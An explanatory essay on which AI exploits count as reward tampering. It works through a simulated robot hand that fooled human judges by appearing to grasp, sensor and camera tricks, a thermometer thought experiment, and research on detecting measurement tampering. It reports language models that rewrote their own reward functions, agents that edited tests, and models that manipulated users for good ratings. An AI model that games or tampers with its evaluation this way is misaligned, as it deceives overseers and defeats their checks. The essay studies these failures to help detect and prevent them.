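# Camera and measurement exploits in robotics and evolution: which cases count as reward tampering?

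## How robots and evolved designs are scored

In AI safety research, reward tampering means a learning system improperly influencing the process that computes its score. Engineers build many systems by having a program try things, measuring the results, and favouring whatever scores high. Sometimes a system scores high without doing the task. A simulated robot hand won approval for what only looked like a grasp on camera, and an evolved circuit that was supposed to oscillate relayed radio signals instead. Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as tampering, and the disagreement depends on details of how the scores were produced.

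### Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for actions that bring it closer to getting the mug into the sink, and negative reward for breaking the mug. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

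One common way of adjusting it is the policy gradient, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out. The policy gives each possible action a probability. The robot runs through a number of attempts, and the algorithm adds up the reward from each attempt to get its return. It then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

average over attempts of [ return × sum of the gradients of log π(action | observation) ],

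where π is the policy. Actions that led to high returns become more probable and actions that led to low returns become less so. The return enters this expression as a bare number. A mug in the sink and a mug that a faulty sensor registers as being in the sink move the policy by the same amount.

Evolutionary search works on a population of candidate designs and does without a single learner. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare it to horse breeding. The computer stores each candidate as data. A fitness function gives every candidate a score; for a legged robot this might be the distance it walks before it falls. Selection means that the program copies the high scorers, and mutation means that it makes small random changes to the copies. Then it scores the new generation and starts again. (Some experiments have no explicit fitness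 function. Digital organisms compete for processor time and storage, and the ones that manage to copy themselves persist.)

Both methods keep whatever scores well and have no other measure of success. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move over land, and scored each one by its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or something snake-like. Early runs instead produced tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over, some of them turning somersaults to prolong the motion. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. Lehman and colleagues think this kind of exploit is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners, since a loophole in the measure is often easier to reach than the intended result.

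### One score, from event to update

A score goes through several steps before it has any effect, and the backflip experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) shows all of them. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define, so the researchers had a person judge the simulated robot's attempts.

1. The simulator computes the position and speed of each part of the robot's body. A backflip either happens here or does not.
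2. A program cuts two stretches out of the robot's behaviour and turns them into video clips, each one to two seconds long.
3. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the experiments with contractors this took three to five seconds on average.
4. A reward model, which is a learned program that predicts how a human would judge behaviour, turns these choices into a number for every moment of the robot's activity.
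5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy so as to increase the sum of those numbers, and the changed behaviour supplies material for new clips.

The step from choices to numbers uses a formula that also underlies chess ratings. Let A and B be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The reward model then predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

P = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

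If two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to about 88. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that these predictions fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten would be random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

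The policy therefore learns from a prediction of how a person would judge video of a simulated robot. That person sees very little of the robot's behavior. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's own account of the work, reports that training the backflip took about 900 answers and less than an hour of the evaluator's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model scored the rest by extrapolation.

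A formula can replace the judge. The same team spent two hours writing one for the backflip. It multiplies a reading of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height and a few other quantities. The formula worked, though OpenAI found the resulting flip much less elegant. Most evolutionary experiments use such a formula from the start. In either case, the reward process is everything that turns events into a score: sensors, human judges, reference files, and the formula or learned model that computes the number.

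### Where the score can go wrong

Problems can arise in the simulation itself, before anything is measured. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designers had assumed that the simulated physics ruled this out.

The next part of the scoring process is the sensor or camera. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that steps into the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which from then on reports the maximum. The robot hand is a real case of a misleading view, but no hardware failed. A person watched a clip filmed from one angle and drew the wrong conclusion.

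A reward formula can be flawed even when the sensor works perfectly. In a Lego experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, and every reading of its height was accurate.

An agent can exploit errors in a learned reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the reward model's score rose while the actual game score collapsed. Fresh human feedback during training helps to prevent this, because people can mark down the exploit once it appears in the clips they review. In theory,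 an agent could also change the score stored in the computer's memory. For example, a bug in the game Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could use to give itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of this kind "somewhat contrived".

The update can also fail. The algorithm may explore too little or stop improving too soon, and so produce poor behaviour even when the score is good. This is a failure of learning and doesn't count as tampering.

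In all the other failures, the system received a different score from the one the designers had in mind. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of the later vocabulary, distinguishes observed reward from intended reward. Observed reward is what the system receives from whatever measures it, while intended reward is what it would receive if the measurement tracked what the designers wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the course. Its observed reward was excellent, but its intended reward was close to zero if the designers cared about finishing the race.

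The system receives only the observed reward, which limits how well it can be expected to perform, as Everitt and colleagues proved in a 2017 paper. Their proof pairs a world in which every true reward lies between 0 and 1 with a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the measuring error changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. No policy can distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. If the designers can rule out neither world, any policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot in the shower cannot tell from its rewards alone whether the false reading is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Someone has to supply further information, such as a set of situations in which the measurement is known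 to be sound.

### Gaming and tampering

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework. The answers are right and the teacher marks them as usual, so the student gets full marks without having learned the material.

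Suppose the student instead does the homework badly, then finds the teacher's answer key and changes it to match the wrong answers. The marks are as high as with copying, and the student has learned just as little. But copying exploits the fact that right answers are imperfect evidence of learning and leaves the marking alone, whereas altering the key changes the marking. Everitt and colleagues drew this line in 2021. They reserved "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which here means altering the key, and excluded the gaming of a reward function, which here means copying.

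The distinction between gaming and tampering matters in practice because the two problems call for different fixes. Leike and colleagues point out that designers can address gaming by making the reward model more accurate. Greater accuracy may not help against tampering, and designers may instead have to protect the software, hardware and human feedback that the reward model depends on.

The distinction between gaming and tampering is harder to apply to sensors. The 2021 paper divides tampering into interference with the reward function and interference with the information that reaches it. An example of the second kind is an imaginary self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Yet the same paper later calls this kind of interference "a specific variety of gaming", in which the reward function gives the wrong reward because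 its input is false. The two statements are consistent only if "gaming" has a narrower meaning in the first than in the second. Krakovna and colleagues also use the term broadly, listing reward tampering among the challenges of solving specification gaming. Several of the best-known robot cases are camera tricks, which may therefore count as both gaming and tampering.

The same difficulty arises when people give the feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies language models that manipulate users into giving good ratings. The paper calls this "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as a change in preferences. It acknowledges that the mathematics would allow either term.

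For some time it mattered little whether an exploit was called tampering. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that current agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that is now out of date. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published experiments, describes work from 2024 in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. Rewriting a reward function is tampering on almost any definition, though it happened in fewer than one per cent of trials, and the reviewers caution that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

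Most cases from robotics and evolution are less clear, and there is a standing argument that the designers are responsible for all of them. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, because the designers had used the game score as a stand-in for progress. Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to that choice of score, since the agents could not know that anyone disapproved. This seems right for NetHack. But the argument goes too far if it covers every case, because it would apply equally to an optimiser that alters the answer key. The designer made a mistake by leaving the key within reach, and the optimiser only kept what scored well.

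Checking whether the final result was good doesn't settle the matter either. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of AI agents whose work has to pass software tests, counts forbidden edits to the tests as reward hacking even when the agent's answer is correct. Someone who checked only the submitted work could find nothing wrong with the same episode. Other researchers judge by the outcome, the incentive or the mechanism, and reach different verdicts on the same robot or circuit. This leaves open what makes a wrong score the system's tampering rather than the designer's mistake.

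## Three criteria for tampering: outcome, incentive and mechanism

A hypothetical heating controller earns points based on a thermometer's reading. The room is at 15 degrees and the designers want it at 20. The controller receives ten points, minus one for every degree between the reading and 20, so it starts out earning five. Four things could happen next. The controller could heat the room to 20, or it could leave the room cold and warm the sensor to 20 with a lamp. It could knock the sensor, which from then on reads 10. Or it could do nothing, and the sensor could drift up to 20 by itself.

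Most people would say that the lamp case is tampering and the heating case is honest work, but the knock and drift cases are harder to classify. The verdict depends on whether tampering means a score that no longer reflects the task (outcome), interference that increases reward (incentive), or a particular kind of cause, either in the measurement or inside the system (mechanism). These three criteria are an analytical device drawn from separate literatures on corrupted rewards, causal diagrams, faked measurements and the nature of agency, which were mostly written about other problems and were not meant as competing definitions of tampering. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on reward tampering supplies much of the incentive criterion and one version of the mechanism criterion.

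### The outcome criterion

In 2017 Everitt and colleagues built a model meant to cover every case in which an agent observes the wrong reward. In the usual mathematical form of reinforcement learning, each state of the world has a reward. They added a corruption function C, which takes the true reward in a state (the intended reward) and returns the observed reward:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s).

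The subscript means the distortion can differ from state to state. Where the measurement is accurate, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. For the household robot in the shower, C_s returns the maximum whatever the true reward is. When the lamp is on and the room is still at 15 degrees, C_s turns a true reward of five into ten.

The model is deliberately broad, so the same function describes both the CoastRunners boat and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. It leaves out little except ordinary noise. A thermometer that errs by a random tenth of a degree in either direction is right on average, and most learning methods can cope with that. Corruption is worse because the error can be systematic and large. The paper considers the assumption that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small amount, but notes that all of its examples violate it.

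A weak outcome criterion would count any such gap as tampering. The 2017 paper doesn't propose this as a definition, and it would be a poor one, because C depends on the state regardless of how the state came about. The lamp and the drift both leave the room at 15 and the reading at 20, so both count as tampering under the weak criterion.

The strong form also requires that the system's behaviour opened or widened the gap, compared with what would have happened under some baseline behaviour. If the baseline is doing nothing, the lamp creates a gap of five points. The knock creates a gap of the same size in the other direction, since the controller observes zero and deserves five. The drift would have happened anyway, so the idle controller did not tamper.

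Whether a system has opened a gap between measurement and reality depends on the baseline it is compared with. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, discuss a similar comparison in "impact measures", which penalise a system for changing a person's preferences relative to a world in which the system did nothing or took some safe default action. They regard the rigorous definition of impact as an open question, and they warn that the penalty gives the system a reason to stop people from developing new interests, since that would also depart from the baseline. The same problem arises with the thermometer. A controller that recalibrates a drifting sensor departs from the do-nothing baseline, but it closes the gap between the reading and the temperature, so the strong form has to count only gaps that widen. The choice of baseline also affects how omissions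 are judged. If the baseline is a controller that recalibrates its sensor every week, then a controller that did nothing while its sensor drifted did open the gap.

Even with the baseline settled, the outcome criterion is too broad. The CoastRunners boat found a high-scoring circuit without altering the scoring. But it still opened a gap between its score and its performance in the race, since a boat that stayed at the start would have neither scored points nor finished. On this criterion, most specification gaming counts as tampering, and the distinction between exploiting a scoring system and altering it is lost. A defender can say that someone deciding whether to trust a score doesn't much care how it went wrong, and that an outsider can often check for a gap without examining the system's internals. That is a good answer for an audit, but a weaker one when the designers want to repair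 the system, because gaming and tampering need different repairs.

The outcome criterion also misses cases. If the controller heats the room to 20 degrees and also jams the sensor at 20, the score is correct even though the sensor no longer measures anything. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) found such cases when they built test data for language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Their items were short programs in which a diamond either stays in a vault or leaves it, followed by three checks for its presence. In half of the data they generated, the diamond was safe and every check passed, but at least one check would have passed without the diamond. They left these items out of the validation set because either a detector of diamonds or a detector of tampering would serve their purpose. The outcome criterion could be extended to ask whether the score would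 still be right on a colder day, but that question is already about how the measurement works.

### The incentive criterion

On the incentive criterion, influence on the reward process counts as tampering if it is a means to more reward under the objective being optimised. The usual tool for finding such means is the causal influence diagram, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use to study what a trained system would gain from controlling. A square node stands for a decision, a diamond for the quantity that the system optimises, and a round node for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it decides. In the heating example two routes lead to the reward:

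decision → room temperature → reading → reward

decision → warmth of the sensor alone → reading → reward

Everitt and colleagues call an event an instrumental goal, or a means of obtaining reward, if the system can cause the event and the event raises the observed reward. Warming the sensor with the lamp meets both conditions. The controller can also knock the sensor, but it loses five points for doing so. Upward drift would raise the reward, but the controller cannot cause it.

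It may seem obvious that only feasible events should count. An earlier definition did not require it, and Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, showed what went wrong: a chess program would always have had an incentive towards its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way of causing it. The later definition, the *instrumental control incentive*, avoids this by means of a thought experiment. Pick a variable X. Let X alone take the value it would have had if the system had chosen some other action d, and leave everything else as it was. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, such a switch changes the expected reward:

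E[reward when X takes its value under d] ≠ E[reward].

Suppose the heater is broken, so every optimal policy uses the lamp. Let X be the sensor's extra warmth and let d be leaving the lamp off. Changing only X to its value under d lowers the reading from 20 to 15 and the reward from 10 to 5, so the agent has an incentive to control X. The lamp also brightens the room, but brightness earns no points, so changing only the brightness leaves the reward at 10. The brightness is therefore a side effect.

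Because the formula uses "≠" rather than "greater than", a controller that would lose reward if its sensor were knocked has an incentive concerning the sensor's calibration, even if only to leave it alone. Distinguishing the lamp case from the knock case requires the simpler condition that the event itself must raise the reward.

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X, meaning that some choice of numbers would produce one, if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The real numbers may still produce no incentive. A lamp too weak to warm the sensor gets the same arrows as a strong one, and if the room is already at 20 and earns the maximum reward, there is nothing left to gain. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn that a diagram can establish only the absence of instrumental goals. Even that depends on a correct drawing. A designer who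 doesn't know that the lamp affects the sensor will leave out that arrow and conclude that the sensor is safe.

The test should also be applied to how the reading depends on the room, because control over that dependence is suspicious. The reading itself lies between decision and reward even in the honest case, since a heater is supposed to change it. The 2021 tampering paper gives the dependence its own node.

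A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. If the controller loses three points for using the heater and one for using the lamp, heating nets seven points and the lamp nets nine. Swapping the penalties makes heating the better choice, but the arrows stay the same. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), warns that if corrupting sensors is easier than achieving the goal, people may unintentionally build powerful systems that corrupt sensors. A controller has a reason to avoid the lamp if it also steers by the thermometer that determines its reward, because turning on the lamp makes it lose track of the room's temperature. A separate thermometer for its own use would remove this disincentive.

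The strongest objection to the incentive criterion is that an incentive belongs to a set-up, not to an act. The four runs share a room, lamp and scoring rule, so the incentive to warm the sensor is present in all of them, including the one in which the controller heats the room as intended. Finding the incentive doesn't show why a particular policy acted as it did, since a controller in its first minute of training may switch on the lamp at random. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behaviour imperfectly, and only if the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it.

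Even when a behaviour begins by chance, an incentive can explain why it lasts, because training and selection keep behaviours that raise the score. If a random flick of the lamp raises the reading, the flick becomes more probable and eventually habitual. Incentives also show designers where to intervene. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a recommender system is rewarded for clicks, so it may gain by making its users emotional, since their clicks may then be easier to predict. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, it no longer has an incentive to change the user's opinions, but it still has reason to offer things people want. Ward and colleagues observe, in their discussion of reward hacking, that adding a watchful assistant to help the human judge leaves the system's incentive to influence the human's preferences in place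 and gives it a further incentive to deceive the assistant.

### The mechanism criterion, external version

The external version of the mechanism criterion is based on how the system affects the measurement, regardless of payoffs. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function relies on an assumed relationship between what it observes and the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is normal. For example, if a robot shares a camera with its reward function, the relationship changes every time the robot turns its head. The system tampers with the input when it changes the relationship "beyond its intended range of variation". In symbols, the observation is O(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ determines how the task-relevant features appear in the observation. The system tampers if it pushes Θ outside the range the designers intended.

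A working thermometer reads the room temperature. Under the lamp it reads five degrees too high, and after the knock it reads five degrees too low. If the designers allowed for half a degree of error, both changes are far out of range. The direction doesn't matter, so the knock is tampering here even though it lowers the controller's score. The paper suggests, loosely, that one can determine the relationship by changing the feature and observing the input. It helps to compare the whole relationship, not just its slope. With the lamp on, each extra degree in the room still adds a degree to the reading, so someone who checked only whether the sensor responds would find nothing wrong.

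The words "task-relevant" matter because a sensor can still be accurate about something when its readings no longer track the room. The thermometer heated by the lamp still gives the correct temperature of its own bulb, and a camera with a picture in front of it still shows that picture.

The same paper treats interference with the reward function similarly. The designers rely on certain conditions, such as nobody rewriting the function's code or manipulating the feedback that trains it, and the system tampers if it makes one of those conditions fail. To identify tampering, someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designers were relying on, because a mathematical description of states and rewards doesn't include this information. The CoastRunners boat visited states that the reward function scored too highly, but it did not tamper in either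 sense, since it changed neither the function nor the information going into it.

Designers seldom write down the intended range. If they decide what was out of range after they have seen the exploit, they are only using the criterion to label behavior they dislike. Turning its head is normally within a cleaning robot's intended range, but the robot could turn its head to the wall so that the mess is out of view. The definition alone doesn't settle whether that is within range.

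One answer is to fix the range in advance with a set of cases the designers can vouch for, and two lines of work on detecting tampering do roughly this. Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering as subverting several measurements at once so that a task appears to have succeeded when it has not. In one of their vault programs, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, after other code has overwritten the check for shine and the vault's description of its contents. All three checks pass even though the diamond is gone, which the researchers call a fake positive. A detector receives a trusted set of programs, in which the checks always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, in which they may not. It must rank real positives above fake ones. The trusted set serves as the intended range. The researchers suggest that in practice one might collect it early in training,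 while a model still imitates human demonstrations and people understand what it is doing.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but none did on a data set about whether computer code is correct. The researchers also planted the discrepancies themselves and did not train any system to tamper. Their label is a hybrid of outcome and mechanism. A positive counts as fake because the diamond is gone, which is an outcome, and the mechanism matters only as something a detector might pick up.

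ARC puts the mechanism first. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022; ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will see. In the trusted cases, the diamond keeps appearing on camera because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. The test for a new input is whether that explanation still holds. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image doesn't change but the explanation fails, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It also fails if the robber feeds false pictures to the cameras. According to ARC, it would fail even for a replica that was perfect atom by atom, since the atoms normally stay put because they resist small disturbances, and here a large disturbance happened to put everything back. ARC admits that there is not yet an adequate account of what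 an "explanation" is, though the proposal depends on one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the idea to language models, looking for a signal that an episode is anomalous without assuming what triggers it. It too deals with planted anomalies, since researchers altered its test data sets on purpose.

Reference cases make the range less arbitrary, but we still have to choose how to describe the normal reason for a reading. If sunshine warms the room to 20, the reading is an anomaly if the normal reason is "the radiator warmed the room", but not if it is "the air around the sensor is as warm as the rest of the room". The drifting sensor reads 20 for an abnormal reason even though the controller never touched it, so a faulty measurement counts as tampering only if the system caused the fault.

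### The mechanism criterion, internal version

Two controllers can switch on the same lamp and affect the sensor in the same way, but for different reasons. One follows a fixed routine that turns on every device in order. The other has some internal representation of how the lamp, the sensor and the score are connected, and switches on the lamp because of it. Under the internal version of the mechanism criterion, only the second counts as tampering. It may be possible to apply this criterion without inspecting the controller's internals, because if something in the controller tracks the measuring process and drives its behaviour, the behaviour should change when the measurement works differently.

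*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this idea. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that is after cheese will start choosing left, given enough trials to learn of the change.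 It will also start choosing left if the ice gets so bad that it slips three times out of four. A further experiment tests whether the mouse's position is a means or an end, by making the chance of getting cheese independent of position. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position only ever mattered as a way of getting cheese.

The same experiments can be run on the heating controller. An experimenter could put a shield between the lamp and the sensor and see whether the controller stops using the lamp, or stop rewarding the sensor reading and see whether the controller still adapts to changes in the sensor.

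Applying these tests requires deciding what counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are frozen after training and will not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. Kenton and colleagues think that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires considering a system together with the process that created it. Evolved circuits raise the same question of whether the agent is the circuit or the search that produced it.

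The internal version of the test has a problem whether or not the training process counts as part of the system. If training is excluded, the test misses the tampering controller, because a frozen controller will keep shining its lamp at the shield and nothing in it tracks the measurement. If training is included, something does track the measurement, but the honest controller also passes the test, because everything that learns from a measurement is sensitive to how the measurement works. If the thermometer had read five degrees too high throughout training, for example, the honest controller would have learned to stop heating when the room reached 15 degrees. So when training is included, the internal version can't identify tampering by itself, and one also has to ask whether the behaviour affected the reading by a route that bypassed the room.

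A sharper test applies to systems that can still adapt after training. According to Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. When an agent acts for several reasons, the formal definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good, which excludes side effects.

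In the lamp case, the test is to hold the sensor at 20 by some other means. If the controller then leaves the lamp off, it had been using the lamp to warm the sensor. If it still switches the lamp on, warming the sensor does not fully explain why it used the lamp, and perhaps it was just switching on its devices in turn.

Ward and colleagues apply a behavioural form of the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those normal levels, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

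The behavioural test matches the definition exactly only for an agent that would act optimally under every such change and that changes its behaviour only for a gain. Real systems don't reliably meet these conditions. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives, since its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. An experiment on a sensor could mislead in the same way if it did more than hold the reading fixed.

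Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from its decision through that outcome to what it optimises. The same test applies to incentives, so a diagram without such a chain rules out both. But an incentive concerns what an optimal policy would gain from, while establishing intention means finding out why this policy acted, which takes an experiment on the system itself or a rerun of its training.

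That is also the main weakness of the internal version. Nobody can run an experiment on an exploit that survives only as an anecdote, and a very simple design may have nothing inside it that could track anything, even if it completely corrupts the measurement. It seems strange to say that no tampering took place because the design was too simple. I think the best argument for the internal version is that a controller that tracks the measurement will look for another way to warm the sensor once someone moves the lamp, whereas one with a fixed habit becomes harmless. Everitt and colleagues leave open how sophisticated a controller must be to do this, and remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

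### The thermometer under each criterion

In the table, the baseline for the strong outcome criterion is doing nothing, and the intended range is half a degree. The verdicts apply to the finished controller, not to its training.

| | Heats the room | Warms the sensor with a lamp | Knocks the sensor | Does nothing while the sensor drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room / reading (degrees) | 20 / 20 | 15 / 20 | 15 / 10 | 15 / 20 |
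| Observed / intended reward | 10 / 10 | 10 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 10 / 5 |
| Outcome, weak form | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome, strong form | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incentive | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mechanism, external | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mechanism, internal | No | Only if the lamp's effect on the reading drives its use | Not if it was an accident | Not if the controller was merely idle |

The lamp case counts as tampering on every criterion except possibly the internal one, which makes it a good textbook example. If the controller was only trying its devices one after another, even the lamp case fails the internal criterion.

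The criteria differ most on the knock. It ruins the measurement and opens a gap, but no optimiser of this reward would keep doing it. That lack of incentive depends on how the reward is calculated, not on the act itself. If the designers rewarded the *rise* in the reading over the day, the same knock would be an instrumental goal, because a controller could knock the sensor down in the morning, heat the room a little, set the sensor straight by evening and be rewarded for the difference.

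The drift gives the controller an incentive to keep the room cold, even though this seems the easiest case to excuse because the controller did nothing. Once the sensor reads five degrees too high, heating the room to 20 would raise the reading to 25 and cut the observed reward from ten to five. An idle controller behaves the same as one that has learned to leave the heater off. To tell them apart, someone would have to correct the sensor and see which one starts to heat.

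## The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp

Almost everything public about the robot hand comes from three sentences and one animation in OpenAI's post of 13 June 2017, about the preference-learning method that had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI warned that the method can produce policies that trick the people judging them, and gave the example of a robot meant to grasp items. The robot instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, "so that it only appeared to be grasping it". The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier for the judges to estimate.

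The accompanying paper by Christiano and colleagues doesn't describe the episode. Its section on new behaviours covers the backflip, a running robot that moves forward on one leg, and a driving game in which the agent keeps level with other cars. The appendix has instructions for judging eight simulated robots, of which the closest to a grasping hand is an arm that moves a green dot towards a red one. DeepMind, which collaborated on the work, published its own post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a day before OpenAI's. It doesn't mention the hand either.

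OpenAI never reported how many clips the judges compared, how often the hand managed a real grasp, or whether it learned to grasp once the white lines were there. The animation that illustrates the trick includes those lines, so the judges who were fooled may have seen a different picture.

### Blocked view or missing depth

The hand "between the camera and the object" seems to have been floating some way in front of the ball rather than blocking the view of it, because the repair added lines that help people judge depth. Those lines would reveal a gap between the hand and the ball, but not a ball hidden behind the hand.

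A single camera records a point's direction but not its distance. If a point lies x to one side of the camera's axis and z in front of the lens, its position in the image is proportional to x/z. A ball 20 centimetres to the side and 100 in front gives 0.2, and so does a fingertip 10 to the side and 50 in front. The two appear at the same place on screen, although they are about half a metre apart. The hand looks larger than it would beside the ball, but that is little help to someone who doesn't know how big it should look.

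Other details point the same way. In the copy of the animation that Krakovna and colleagues included in their 2020 survey of specification gaming, the hand hovers near a yellow sphere, and the viewer can see both. The judging interface in the paper also had a "can't tell" button, and the algorithm discarded any comparison that got this answer. If the hand had simply hidden the ball, a careful judge could have pressed the button, and the clip would have taught the system nothing. The trick needed judges who were confident and wrong. (This assumes that the grasping task used the same interface, which seems likely but which OpenAI did not confirm.)

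Blocking may still have helped, since a hand in front of a ball also covers part of the gap that would reveal the trick. But "occlusion" is probably the wrong word for the main effect. This matters for the verdict because a hand that blocks the view removes information the camera would otherwise have supplied. If the trick relied on missing depth, the camera never supplied that information.

### From a clip to a reward

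In the paper's training loop, the reward model uses the 1952 Bradley–Terry formula to predict which of two clips a person will prefer. The more one clip's predicted reward exceeds the other's, the higher the predicted probability that the person will prefer it. For each recorded choice, the training loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

Suppose a judge compares a clip of the hand hovering in front of the ball with a clip of the hand far off to one side. The untrained reward model gives both the same total, so it predicts a 50 per cent chance of either choice, and its penalty is 0.69. The judge picks the hovering clip, which looks like a grasp. If training then raises the hovering clip's total until it leads by three points, the model gives the judge's choice a 95 per cent probability and the penalty falls to 0.05. Next the judge compares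 hovering with a real grasp. The two look alike, so the judge calls a tie or picks either one, and training brings their totals closer together. The labels don't favour the real grasp. Hovering is surely easier to learn, so the policy will probably learn it first, and switching to a real grasp would then add little reward.

In the paper's simulated robot tasks, the person watches a video clip rendered from the simulation, while the reward model receives only the agent's observations and actions as lists of numbers, such as the height of the body and the speed of each joint. For Atari games, the reward model receives images instead. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports which kind of input the reward model received in the grasping task.

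If the hand was set up like the other robots, and its observations included the ball's position, the reward model had enough information to tell a real grasp from a false one. It would have learned to ignore the difference because the human judges who supplied the labels could not see it. It would also have learned that hand positions along one line earn approval, though none of its inputs showed that the line led to a camera. If the reward model instead received images from the judges' camera, depth was about as hard for it to determine as it was for them.

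The researchers had considered what judges could see. They removed the penalties for large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints) from the standard versions of their robot tasks because a person watching cannot see torque. For a pendulum that could swing off the screen, they told judges to prefer a clip showing the pendulum upright to one with no pendulum in view. A robot can do its task without anyone scoring torque, but a grasping task has to account for depth, because a hand half a metre from the ball isn't holding it.

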